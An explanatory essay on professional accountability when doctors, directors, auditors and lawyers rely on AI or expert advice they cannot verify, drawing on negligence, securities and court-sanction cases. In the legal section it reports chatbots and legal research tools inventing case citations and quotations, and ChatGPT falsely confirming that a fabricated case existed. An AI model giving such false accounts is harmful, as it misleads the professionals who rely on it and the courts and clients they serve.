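# Can professionals remain accountable for advice they cannot independently verify?

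## What makes a professional accountable, and what counts as checking advice

Doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals are accountable for the advice they give and the documents they sign. They must explain their decisions and bear the consequences, such as damages, discipline or loss of a licence. The usual justification is that they can check the work, whether they did it themselves or took it from a junior, a laboratory or a reference book. AI systems now produce diagnoses, legal research and engineering designs that the person signing often cannot check, or cannot check in the time available.

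*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI tool built to detect brain tumours early. The tool flags nothing and she orders no further tests, but the patient has a tumour, which is found only after the harm is irreversible. Suppose the doctor knows, when she signs her report, that the tool finds more early tumours than she does. She can look at the scan again, but she would probably miss any tumour that the tool missed, so she has no way of telling whether this is one of its rare failures.

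More doctors will be in her position as the machines improve. In April 2026 a team including Adam Rodman of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a test of a preview version of OpenAI's o1 model on the records of real emergency patients. *OpenAI o1 model outperforms human doctors in ER diagnoses* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of early emergency cases, against roughly 50 to 55% for physicians. The model worked only from written records, as Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* explains, so the comparison leaves out whatever a doctor learns at the bedside.

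In October Microsoft followed with MAI-DxO, which uses one model to simulate a panel of five doctors, including one who must argue against whatever diagnosis the others favour. It correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors who could look things up managed about 36%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that these doctors were generalists. Specialists might have narrowed the gap. In the emergency study, a doctor who accepted every answer would have done better than on her own, but she would still have been wrong about a third of the time and would have had to answer for each mistake.

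### Claims, discipline and signatures

A patient or client who sues a professional for negligence must prove that the professional owed her a duty of care, that the professional breached it, that she suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person. A professional breaches it by falling below the standard of care, which is the care and skill that a reasonably competent member of the profession would show in the circumstances.

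A claim can fail on any one of these, as in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch died of a cardiac arrest in April 2012, aged 39, the day after a Scottish hospital discharged him. His family argued that the consultant cardiologist, Catherine Labinjoh, should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen as a treatment for suspected inflammation around his heart. They lost in the Scottish courts and again in the UK Supreme Court. The judges found no breach. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, the Scottish courts had also held that the claim would have failed even if Labinjoh had been negligent, because the family had not proved that her failure to mention the drugs caused the death.

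The family had sued the health board that employed Dr Labinjoh, which would have had to pay if the family had won. But she had to explain in evidence what she saw on the heart scan and why she prescribed nothing. Liability, the legal obligation to pay for harm, is only one form of accountability, and it can fall on an employer who took no part in the clinical decision. A rule about who pays for a mistaken AI diagnosis would therefore not settle who has to explain it. In the United States, for instance, the learned intermediary rule lets a maker of prescription drugs or medical devices meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient.

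A licensing body can also discipline a professional without a lawsuit, even if no patient has been harmed. The UK's General Medical Council, in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. It expects the people who created, tested and updated the technology, whether developers, employers or doctors, to remain responsible for that work.

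How much checking a doctor owes is less clear. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) tells doctors to check the accuracy of AI output "as far as is reasonably practicable", and adds that they cannot transfer their registration to an AI system. The US Federation of State Medical Boards sets a stricter standard in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), which makes professionals "responsible for ensuring accuracy and veracity of evidence-based conclusions", as quoted by Law360. The doctor with the brain scan can meet the New Zealand standard, but the American wording, read literally, would require her to guarantee something she has no way to establish.

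Regulators have had few occasions to say which reading they would enforce. The General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, according to the health-service journal HSJ (2026). It closed six of the 2025 complaints at triage and investigated the other two. The Professional Standards Authority's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still left open how far professionals should rely on an AI recommendation, question it or ignore it.

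By signing a document, a professional adopts its contents as her own, and often she also declares that she has done certain work. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into it. An engineer takes legal responsibility for a design by applying her seal, which is a stamp and signature. To do so, she must have had responsible charge of the work, meaning personal control over the engineering decisions. A professional can be penalized for a false declaration even if nobody lost money by it. Some documents, such as prescriptions, also have no effect until the right person signs them. A signature identifies whom to ask about a document, but it doesn't prove that the signer read it.

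### The standard of care

English courts judge a doctor's diagnosis or treatment against the practice of other doctors. The leading case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Mr Bolam received electroconvulsive therapy without muscle relaxants or physical restraint, and the convulsions injured him badly. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge directed that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical opinion", and the hospital won. The UK Supreme Court applied the same test in the McCulloch case. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but the court found it sufficient that a responsible body of opinion supported not prescribing them to a patient who was in no pain and had no clear diagnosis.

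Taken alone, the Bolam test would let a profession excuse any habit that enough of its members shared. The House of Lords qualified it in November 1997 in *Bolitho v City & Hackney HA* (1998). A hospital registrar had failed to attend a small boy with breathing difficulties, who then suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. The defence admitted that her failure to attend was negligent but disputed causation. That depended on whether she would have put a tube into his airway if she had come, and whether it would have been negligent not to. Experts disagreed on the second point. The Lords held that a court may, in a rare case, reject professional opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. They did not think this was such a case, and the claim failed. Lord Browne-Wilkinson added that where a practice involves risks and benefits, an expert opinion supporting it is reasonable only if the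 experts have weighed them.

Both cases make a doctor liable, as Berz puts it, for failing to make a reasonable choice rather than for being wrong. On Berz's analysis, the doctor who missed the tumour starts from a fairly strong position if she relied on a tool recommended by NICE, which evaluates treatments and technologies for the health service in England. Her position weakens if she used the tool on a kind of patient it was not designed for, or ignored an instruction to confirm negative results.

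Under Bolam, a doctor may rely on something she cannot verify if responsible colleagues would have relied on it too, and Bolitho adds that those colleagues need a defensible reason. A measured error rate lower than the doctors' own looks like a good candidate for such a reason. Berz is more cautious, because a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular one, and a system with good overall results may still do poorly for patients under-represented in the training data. Berz would want official endorsement and an intelligible explanation of each output before treating a doctor as bound to follow the system. The negligence cases do not settle whether it is fair to blame someone for an error she could not have found.

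The professional standard also has an exception for disclosing the risks of treatment. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015, UK judges have decided for themselves which risks a doctor must disclose, because patients are entitled to choose which risks they take. Berz argues that a doctor may have to tell patients if a diagnostic system is known to perform worse for people like them.

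American law traditionally gave doctors more protection than people in other trades. In most trades, custom is only evidence of reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand made this point in 1932 in the *T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugs that went to sea without working radios, when he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) quotes the standard treatise on the doctors' privilege of "setting their own legal standards of conduct, merely by adopting their own practices". As late as 2017, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a decision on the ground that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

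That privilege has been shrinking. By Peters's count, about 40% of states had moved to the language of reasonable care by 2000. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law influence US judges, adopted a "reasonable physician" standard. UNLV School of Law's *Chapter 4.B.1* summarizes it as a standard that custom informs but does not determine. But *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) cautions physicians that many courts will continue to rely on prevailing practice for now.

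The choice of test will matter once doctors form habits around AI. If most radiologists came to sign AI-written reports after a glance, a court that treated custom as conclusive would have to accept that as adequate care. A court applying Bolitho or the newer American standard could ask why a glance was thought to be enough. The newer standard would also make it easier for a doctor to defend adopting a well-tested system before her colleagues did.

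### Five ways of checking advice

What a doctor could reasonably have done depends on the kinds of checking available to her. People use "checking" to mean at least five activities, which catch different mistakes.

The most thorough way to check advice is to redo the work. For example, a second engineer calculates the load on a beam without seeing the first engineer's figures. This is independent verification, which means establishing that advice is right without trusting whoever or whatever produced it. It can expose slips, faulty reasoning and omissions, but not a mistake that both engineers share, such as a wrong measurement on the drawing they both used.

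Checking also requires a checker who is good enough. If a doctor with the 36% average from the Microsoft test redoes the work of a system that is right 83% of the time, and their errors are independent, only the system will be right in about 53% of cases (0.83 × 0.64) and only the doctor in about 6% (0.36 × 0.17). The system is therefore right in about nine in ten of the cases where exactly one of them is right, and a doctor who overruled it whenever they disagreed would reduce accuracy from 83% to 36%.

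Comparing the result with a source often takes far less work. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a database to see whether it exists. In medicine, a test can serve the same purpose. One patient in the Microsoft test kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. MAI-DxO connected these symptoms with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet short of fruit, suggested scurvy, and confirmed it with a blood test for vitamin C, according to 凤凰网. A doctor who would never have thought of scurvy can still read that blood test. Comparison catches invented facts and misquotations, but not omissions, such as a better precedent that nobody cited. It is also little help with a clean brain scan, because no existing record would confirm the absence of a tumour.

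Reviewing the basis means examining the inputs, sources and reasons behind a recommendation without working out the answer again. For example, a doctor might read the patient details behind a suggested dose and notice that the weight is two years old. Berz suggests that software could support this kind of review by displaying the features that drove an estimate (such as a lesion's size or growth rate), the uncertainty around it, and whether the patient falls outside the range of the training data. Such a review can reveal bad inputs, use outside the tool's scope and incoherent arguments, but not an error in a step that the software does not display. A plausible explanation may also have little to do with how the system reached its answer. And the reviewer may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

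A sampling check tests a random portion of a system's outputs to estimate how often the rest are wrong. A hospital might have a panel of specialists re-read 300 randomly chosen scans. If they find no errors, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, since a system with a 1% error rate would get through 300 scans without a mistake only about one time in twenty. But an error rate just under 1% still means almost 100 mistakes in 10,000 scans, and the hospital can't tell from the sample which scans they are in. The check can also miss rare faults, since a failure that affects one patient in a thousand has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing among the 300.

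Finally, a professional can trust the producer's credentials, as when a doctor accepts a tool's output because NICE has recommended the tool. This checks the producer rather than the advice, so it screens out untested products and unqualified people but cannot detect errors in the case at hand. Often nobody expects any further check. The law allows justified reliance, which means depending on another's work without redoing it when a court treats this as reasonable.

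A test's good overall record can also mislead a doctor about a single result. Berz gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. If 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, the test will flag 9 of those 10 and about 89 of the other 990. A woman who tests positive therefore has about a 9% chance of having cancer, but a doctor who remembers only the 90% figure may tell her she almost certainly has it.

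The doctor with the brain scan can check whether the images belong to her patient, whether he is similar to the people the developer tested the tool on, and whether his symptoms call for further tests regardless of the tool's output. She cannot learn the tool's miss rate from one patient, but her hospital can estimate it by following up a sample of the scans that the tool cleared, and NICE can examine the evidence before the hospital buys the tool. Whether it was reasonable for her to sign depends partly on whether the hospital and NICE did these checks, and on what they told her about them.

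## Company directors, underwriters and auditors who rely on other experts

The doctor with the brain scan depends on other people's testing. Company directors have been in a similar position for much longer. A banker who joins the board of a construction company cannot audit its accounts himself, but he signs documents that contain them, and investors can sue him if the figures are wrong. US securities law sets out what he may take on trust and what he must investigate.

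### Certified figures at a bowling-alley company

A company that offers securities to the US public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*) lets investors sue over any untrue statement of a material fact in it, and over omissions that make it misleading. They can sue everyone who signed it, all the directors, and the underwriters (the investment banks that sell the securities). Investors do not have to prove that anyone was careless, but each defendant other than the company can avoid liability by proving that she was careful enough. How careful she had to be depends on who vouched for the disputed passage.

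For most passages in the document, a defendant must prove that she made a reasonable investigation, that it gave her reasonable ground to believe the passage was true and complete, and that she did believe it. If the passage rests on the authority of another expert, such as the auditor of the accounts, she only has to prove that she did not believe it was untrue and had no reasonable ground to believe so. The expert has to investigate that passage instead of her, and investors can sue him over it if he consented to be named as having prepared or certified it. The standard of reasonableness is that of a "prudent man" managing his own property.

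In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), the federal court for the Southern District of New York became the first to work through these defences in detail. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in May 1961 and was in bankruptcy proceedings the following year. Its prospectus put the backlog of orders at $6.9 million, when the correct figure was $2.4 million. The auditor, Peat, Marwick, had certified the accounts only up to the end of 1960. Judge Edward McLean rejected some defendants' argument that the lawyers who prepared the prospectus were experts too, so that nobody else had to investigate any of it.

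One defendant, Auslander, was the chairman of a Long Island bank and had joined the board a month before the sale. He signed signature pages with no document attached and never saw the final version. He trusted Peat, Marwick, which also audited his bank, and McLean held that this was a sufficient defence for the 1960 figures. Auslander had no defence for the rest of the prospectus, where he had relied on the word of two company officers he barely knew. He thought that Peat, Marwick was responsible for all the figures, but a careful reading of the prospectus would have shown him that it was not.

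Whether a signatory could rely on the audited figures depended on what else he knew. Kircher, the company's treasurer and an accountant, could not rely on them because he knew that BarChris had counted an alley called Capitol Lanes among its 1960 sales although it was running the alley itself. He argued that the auditors and lawyers could have found everything in the books if they had asked the right questions. McLean replied that Kircher "could not shut his eyes to the facts". Birnbaum, a young in-house lawyer who had also signed, kept his defence for the same figures because nothing showed that he knew the company's books.

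Grant, a director whose law firm advised BarChris, had drafted the prospectus and honestly believed it. He complained that the plaintiffs were in effect asking him to audit his own client. McLean agreed that requiring an audit would be unreasonable, but thought it reasonable to require "a check of matters easily verifiable". Grant had never asked to see the contracts behind the $6.9 million backlog, and reading them required no accounting skill. The underwriters lost on similar grounds. Their lawyers had asked the company's officers good questions but had made almost no attempt to check the answers against the records.

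The audit itself was poor. Peat, Marwick had given most of the work to Berardi, who was about thirty, had not yet qualified as a certified public accountant, knew nothing about bowling and had never been the senior accountant on a job. He did not realize that two alleys on his list, Capitol Lanes and Heavenly Lanes, were the same place. In May 1961 he spent 20½ hours reviewing changes since the audit and missed a severe shortage of cash. McLean found him "too easily satisfied with glib answers" and held that Peat, Marwick had not proved its own defence. Auslander and Birnbaum had therefore been entitled to trust an audit that fell below professional standards. Investors could accept that result more easily because they had a legal claim against the auditor.

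### Warning signs at WorldCom

The telecommunications company WorldCom sold $5 billion of bonds in 2000 and $11.9 billion in 2001. In June 2002 it announced that it had improperly moved more than $3.8 billion out of its operating expenses, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. Investors sued the underwriters, who argued that they were entitled to rely on Arthur Andersen's audits. According to *In re Worldcom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Cote, 2004), they stressed that WorldCom's managers had hidden the fraud from Andersen as well.

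Judge Denise Cote accepted that audited accounts count as an expert's statement, but held that reliance on them "may not be blind". Before the first sale, WorldCom had reported much lower costs for carrying calls, relative to its revenue, than its two closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint. The underwriters pointed out that these figures were public and that nobody else had inferred a fraud from them. Cote did not think this excused them, because she defined a warning sign in *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* as any information that strips a defendant of confidence in the audited figures, whether or not it suggests fraud. She refused to decide the point in the underwriters' favour before trial. A multi-billion-dollar settlement followed, described in the law firm Proskauer's April 2005 client alert, *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, so no jury decided whether a prudent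 banker would have questioned the ratio.

A warning sign does not oblige anyone to repeat the audit. Cote discussed an earlier case in which the underwriters of a software company, Software Toolworks, found a memorandum showing that the company had backdated a sales contract. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, insisted on written confirmation of particular contracts and asked other accounting firms whether the auditor's method was sound. The appeal court held that this investigation was reasonable. If the underwriters had ignored the memorandum, they would have lost the right to rely on the audit.

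Cote also distinguished an expert's certified work from its less thorough work. Andersen had not audited WorldCom's results for the first quarter of 2001, but it had given the underwriters a "comfort letter", which reports on a more limited review. The underwriters could offer the letter as evidence that they had investigated, but it did not turn the figures into an expert's statement, so they did not have the protection available for audited figures.

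Underwriters argued that they had too little time to investigate, a complaint many doctors would recognize. Rule changes in the early 1980s let large companies sell securities within hours of choosing an underwriter, whereas underwriters had previously had weeks to investigate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, answered in 1981 that an underwriter is "never compelled to proceed" before finishing its checks, and suggested that banks study likely clients in advance. Several law professors doubted that this was realistic. One, Donald Langevoort, saw a strong practical case for excusing underwriters from any duty to inquire unless they were reckless. Cote treated such proposals as arguments for changing the law, and applied the law as it stood. The SEC's answer suits a bank better than a hospital, because a bank loses business by postponing a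 bond sale, but a doctor who postpones a diagnosis may harm the patient.

### Choosing advisers and questioning them

Directors also depend on experts for decisions unrelated to a prospectus, such as whether to sell the company. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors are "fully protected" under section 141(e) of the state code if they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers and employees. The same protection covers reliance on an outside adviser if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's professional or expert competence. The adviser must also have been chosen with reasonable care by or on behalf of the company, though not necessarily by the director who relies on the advice.

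Delaware's protection for directors who rely on experts is narrower than the statute's wording suggests. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* criticizes the state's Court of Chancery for fully protecting directors only when they have no personal interest in the transaction and are accused of carelessness. The law firm Skadden (2014) warned that even conscientious directors might not be fully protected after the court's decision in *Rural Metro*.

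In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia held that directors may take advice on their company's accounts but must read and understand them themselves. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission had sued the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group whose 2007 accounts listed as long-term roughly A$2 billion of debt that was due within a year. The directors had relied on the company's finance staff and its auditor, PwC, which had not corrected the error. The court held that each director also had to compare the accounts with what he already knew about the group's borrowing.

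Auditors also need experts, for instance to value a mine or estimate pension costs. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, has a standard, *AS 1210*, on specialists whom the auditor's firm hires from outside. The standard defines a specialist as a person or firm with special skill in a field other than accounting or auditing. This excludes income tax and information technology, which the PCAOB regards as areas of accounting and auditing.

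Under AS 1210, the auditor must assess a specialist's knowledge and ability, check for ties to the audited company, and evaluate the specialist's work before relying on it. PCAOB's *What Was Changed* describes this as a supervisory approach. Specialists who work for the company come under a different standard, as PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) explains, and the PCAOB has strengthened the requirements for evaluating their work.

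The auditor therefore has to do more than Auslander, who could accept the audited figures without investigation. Investors look to the auditor, not Auslander, for an opinion on the accounts, and the specialist's figure becomes part of that opinion. A doctor who signs a diagnosis is more like the auditor than like Auslander. Her patient consults her as the expert, so she cannot easily claim the freedom that section 11 gives to people who rely on someone else's expertise.

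The law on medical consultants is comparable. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a doctor who follows a radiologist's reading as having a duty to "cross-examine" it. She must use her own judgment, refuse plainly unreasonable advice, and ask for clarification if the advice is ambiguous or outside the radiologist's competence. If she follows a clearly unreasonable recommendation without verifying it, she shares the blame. Responsibility moves back to the radiologist if he misrepresented how certain he was or presented speculation as fact, because she then had no fair chance to question him.

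### Whether an AI system can take the expert's place

A professional who justifiably relies on an expert doesn't have to redo the expert's work, but she is still responsible for reading it and noticing what is wrong with it. The rules differ in their other requirements. For example, Delaware lets directors rely on the company's own employees, while AS 1210 requires auditors to check whether an expert has ties to the company. Together, the rules cover whether the expert was competent, carefully chosen and independent, whether the advice fell within the scope of the work, whether there were warning signs, and whether anyone could question or sue the expert.

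An AI system does not fit the words of the statutes. Section 11 refers to a person "whose profession gives authority" to a statement and who has consented to be named. If a company printed an AI system's valuation of its property in a prospectus, the directors would presumably have to investigate it like any other passage that no expert had certified. A human appraiser could certify the valuation, but she would then need to make a reasonable investigation of her own. Section 141(e) also uses the word "person", but directors could probably still rely on a report that a finance officer had prepared with AI, because they would be relying on the officer. Courts or legislatures could extend these provisions to AI, so whether AI can meet the conditions behind them matters more than the current wording.

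Competence is the easiest to establish. A hospital can test a diagnostic system on thousands of past cases, which gives it more evidence than most patients have about their radiologist and far more than BarChris's investors had about Berardi. The results apply only to the version tested and to patients like those in the test, so they may no longer hold after the developer updates the model.

Professionals can also carefully select what they rely on, or an institution can do it for them, as in Delaware. But nobody has made a careful selection when a doctor consults a chatbot that no one at the hospital has examined. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) say they believe that people in most organizations already use AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They cite *ASIC v Healey* among other cases to argue that directors ought to know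 about the resulting harm.

Independence is harder to establish. The developer profits from sales, so its own test results deserve some of the caution that McLean applied to company officers talking to underwriters. Outside testing can address that conflict of interest, but it helps less when several checkers share a source of error. The BarChris prospectus put the company's liability at 25% of the debt on certain financing deals, when the agreements made it liable for all of it. The company's lawyer, the underwriters' lawyer and the auditor all missed this, and none of them had read the agreements. Three AI reviews of one scan could likewise all make the same mistake if they used the same underlying model.

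A hospital that relies on an AI tool needs a statement of which uses the tool's approval covers, just as Peat, Marwick's report identified the accounts and dates it covered. A tool approved for finding tumours in adult brain scans can come with such a statement. A general-purpose chatbot will answer a question about a child's scan or a drug dose in the same confident style, whether or not anyone has tested it on such questions. Good results on one task are no more reason to trust its answers on an untested one than Andersen's name was to trust a comfort letter.

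The condition about warning signs works badly whether or not the doctor suspects a mistake. The doctor with the clean brain scan may meet it only because a missed tumour leaves nothing for her to notice. Knowing that the tool sometimes fails cannot by itself make her reliance unreasonable, or nobody could rely on an audit either. When she disagrees with a tool that is right much more often than she is, her disagreement may be only weak evidence of a mistake, which is part of the case for making doctors follow validated AI. A fact that the tool did not have is much stronger evidence. Kircher lost his protection because he knew that BarChris had not sold the alley, and a doctor who knows that the scan belongs to another patient is in the same position.

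After hearing the auditor's explanation, the Software Toolworks underwriters also obtained confirmation of the contracts and consulted other firms. A doctor can question many AI systems and get an immediate reply, but any defence of the diagnosis comes from the same system that may have made the error. Yao would require developers to show sources, levels of confidence, and where the training data are limited. A doctor can check the sources independently of the system. A confidence score helps only if someone has measured how often the system is right when it reports that score.

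The last condition is not met, because nobody can sue an AI system. In a dissent that Cote quoted, US Supreme Court Justice Lewis Powell argued that when accountants blunder, the fault lies with them and not with those who relied on them in good faith. That reasoning depends on having accountants to hold responsible. Andersen, the last remaining defendant in the WorldCom case, settled five weeks into its trial, according to a news report held by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. A patient may have a claim against the developer of a diagnostic tool, but the developer never examined her and did not sign her diagnosis. If a court excused the doctor as McLean excused Auslander, there might be no one who had taken responsibility for the reading of her scan. A developer could change that by agreeing to take responsibility for individual results, as Peat, Marwick did when it let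 BarChris print its report.

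## Court filings with case citations invented by AI

A case citation gives the parties' names, a volume and page, and a year, so a lawyer can look it up in a legal database within a minute. That is much easier than reading the contracts that Grant, the BarChris director, never asked to see. A lawyer who cites an invented case has skipped a check she could easily have made, so a court can punish her without demanding anything beyond her abilities.

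The problem became widely known in 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in the federal court in Manhattan. A passenger hurt on a flight from El Salvador had sued after the two-year time limit, and his lawyers needed precedents for extending it. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo et al., 2026) recounts that the lawyers' brief cited six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up, complete with quotations. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes, according to *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a review of such cases by the legal-data company Vaquill. Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found bad faith because they had avoided finding out the truth and had misled the court.

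### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal trial court to certify that she has made a reasonable inquiry. She also certifies that, as far as she knows, the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, and the filing is not meant to harass anyone or cause delay. She does not certify that she is right, so she can lose every argument in a brief without breaking the rule. But the federal appeals court in New York held in *Park v. Kim* that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on (quoted by Vaquill).

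Blaming the software doesn't explain why a lawyer signed a draft without looking up the cases it cited. If she proves that a chatbot wrote a false citation and that she never checked it, she has proved the violation. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disciplined two immigration lawyers over non-existent cases and misattributed quotations. The judges placed the breach "at the point of signing and filing", so it generally makes no difference whether a machine or a person invented the case.

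A lawyer might argue instead that she justifiably relied on the tool, as Auslander relied on BarChris's auditor. Some of the first lawyers to face sanctions said they had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases, or had taken it for a database like Westlaw. Restrepo and colleagues think that ethics guidance since 2024 has largely ruled out this defence. It does not work for specialist products either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and others in which leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they look up real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but it is hardly reasonable for a lawyer to accept even a small risk of citing a fictitious case when she could remove that risk in a minute.

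The English High Court took much the same position in June 2025 in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which it heard together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man suing his local council. In the other case, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. It referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that such conduct could amount to contempt of court.

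### A family winery in Oregon

The largest US penalty for AI-invented citations as of October 2026 arose from a lawsuit over a winery. Joanne Couvrette sought $12 million from two of her brothers, who she said had tricked their mother into giving up the winery, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Stephen Brigandi, a San Diego lawyer, represented her for free. He had no Oregon licence, so a Portland lawyer, Timothy Murphy, served as local counsel.

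Reports of *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* differ on how many fabrications Brigandi's briefs contained. Mealey's' *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) counts more than 20 fake citations and quotes, while other reports mention 15 cases. Both figures are consistent with the December 2025 order as Vaquill describes it. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke found 15 non-existent cases across three briefs and eight fabricated quotations attributed to real authorities, for a total of 23 items. The briefs also quoted from some of the non-existent cases, but he did not impose an additional fine for those quotations.

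Clarke used the scale of fines that the Oregon Court of Appeals had set nine days earlier in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (Lagesen, 2025). At $500 for each false case and $1,000 for each false quotation, Brigandi's fine came to $15,500. In March 2026 Clarke also ordered the two lawyers to pay $94,704.38 of the brothers' legal fees, 85% from Brigandi and 15% from Murphy, which brought the total to $110,204.38. He explained that "attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", and that some might decide the time saved was worth a known fine for each fake.

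After the brothers' lawyers found the first two fakes in April 2025, Brigandi filed a notice of errata that explained nothing, and then a reply brief with six more invented cases. Under threat of sanctions, he filed amended briefs that dropped the false cases but kept the statements of law attributed to them. In one place, he only removed the quotation marks from an invented passage. Clarke called this an attempted "coverup".

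The judge also dismissed Couvrette's claims permanently, partly because unrebutted evidence suggested that she had drafted the briefs herself with AI. LexBlog quotes Murphy as saying it had never occurred to him that Brigandi might be putting his name to her work, "but it seemed like that's what was happening". In July 2026 Brigandi told the court that he had never used AI. That may well be true, but under Rule 11 he was answerable for the briefs regardless of who wrote them.

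### Two appeals in the Sixth Circuit

*Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) lists more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in briefs by two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, for appeals that arose from a city's fireworks show. For example, the lawyers cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* as authority that a certain sanctions law does not apply to people who represent themselves. The volume and page they gave led to unrelated decisions of another court. There is a real case of that name, but in it the Sixth Circuit upheld sanctions under that law.

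The court ordered both men to supply a copy of every case they had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how they had checked the citations. They replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit slaps steep sanctions on two lawyers for fake citations* (2026) notes that the judges never expressly found that AI was to blame. They did not need to, because they adopted a rule from a California decision, *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), that no filing should contain a citation, whatever its source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

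Rule 11 does not govern appeals, and the appeals courts' own rule on frivolous appeals allows only costs and legal fees. The judges therefore used their inherent authority, which required a finding of bad faith, to fine each lawyer $15,000. They also ordered the lawyers to pay double the other side's costs, plus its legal fees for all three appeals.

Three weeks later the same court dealt with a more sympathetic lawyer, Steven Howe, who had practised for 40 years without a disciplinary finding. He was the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing against his sentence in a drugs case. A member of his staff uploaded the trial documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product, and Howe then worked on its draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

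Howe's brief in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026) cited only real authorities, but three quotations did not appear in the sources he gave for them. The brief also said the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. The judges held that citing real cases did not excuse Howe. They rejected his reliance on staff to supervise the AI's work, and warned lawyers to understand how a tool can fail even if a trusted legal publisher supplies it.

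Howe admitted everything and did not have to pay a fine. He lost his fee and his place on the case, and the court sent its opinion to the disciplinary authorities. His client, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait for a new lawyer to start again.

Irion and Egli received heavier penalties partly because they had disciplinary records, but courts elsewhere have also been much harder on lawyers who would not explain themselves. An Oregon firm that promptly admitted to two invented citations received no sanctions, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles*. In *LNU v. Blanche* the judges said they imposed severe discipline, including a six-month suspension, because of repeated failures of candour. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's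 *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

### Whether sanctions have reduced the number

Most published counts come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris. It held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025), about 712 at the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 1,545 on 4 June 2026, the latest dated count (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). On average, it grew by fewer than three cases a day between May and December 2025 and by more than five a day between January and early June 2026.

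Some of those additions may be old decisions that Charlotin found late, but Canadian figures sorted by year of decision show the same trend. National Magazine (2026) counts seven Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025, and 51 in 2026 by 13 April. In about three quarters of these decisions, the court found or presumed that AI had invented the citations.

Sanctions have not stopped the growth in these filings. Willison had hoped publicity about an early case would "inoculate a lot of lawyers", but by 2025 he called that assumption naive. In *Whiting*, Bush justified the $15,000 fines partly by saying that smaller ones had "plainly been inadequate".

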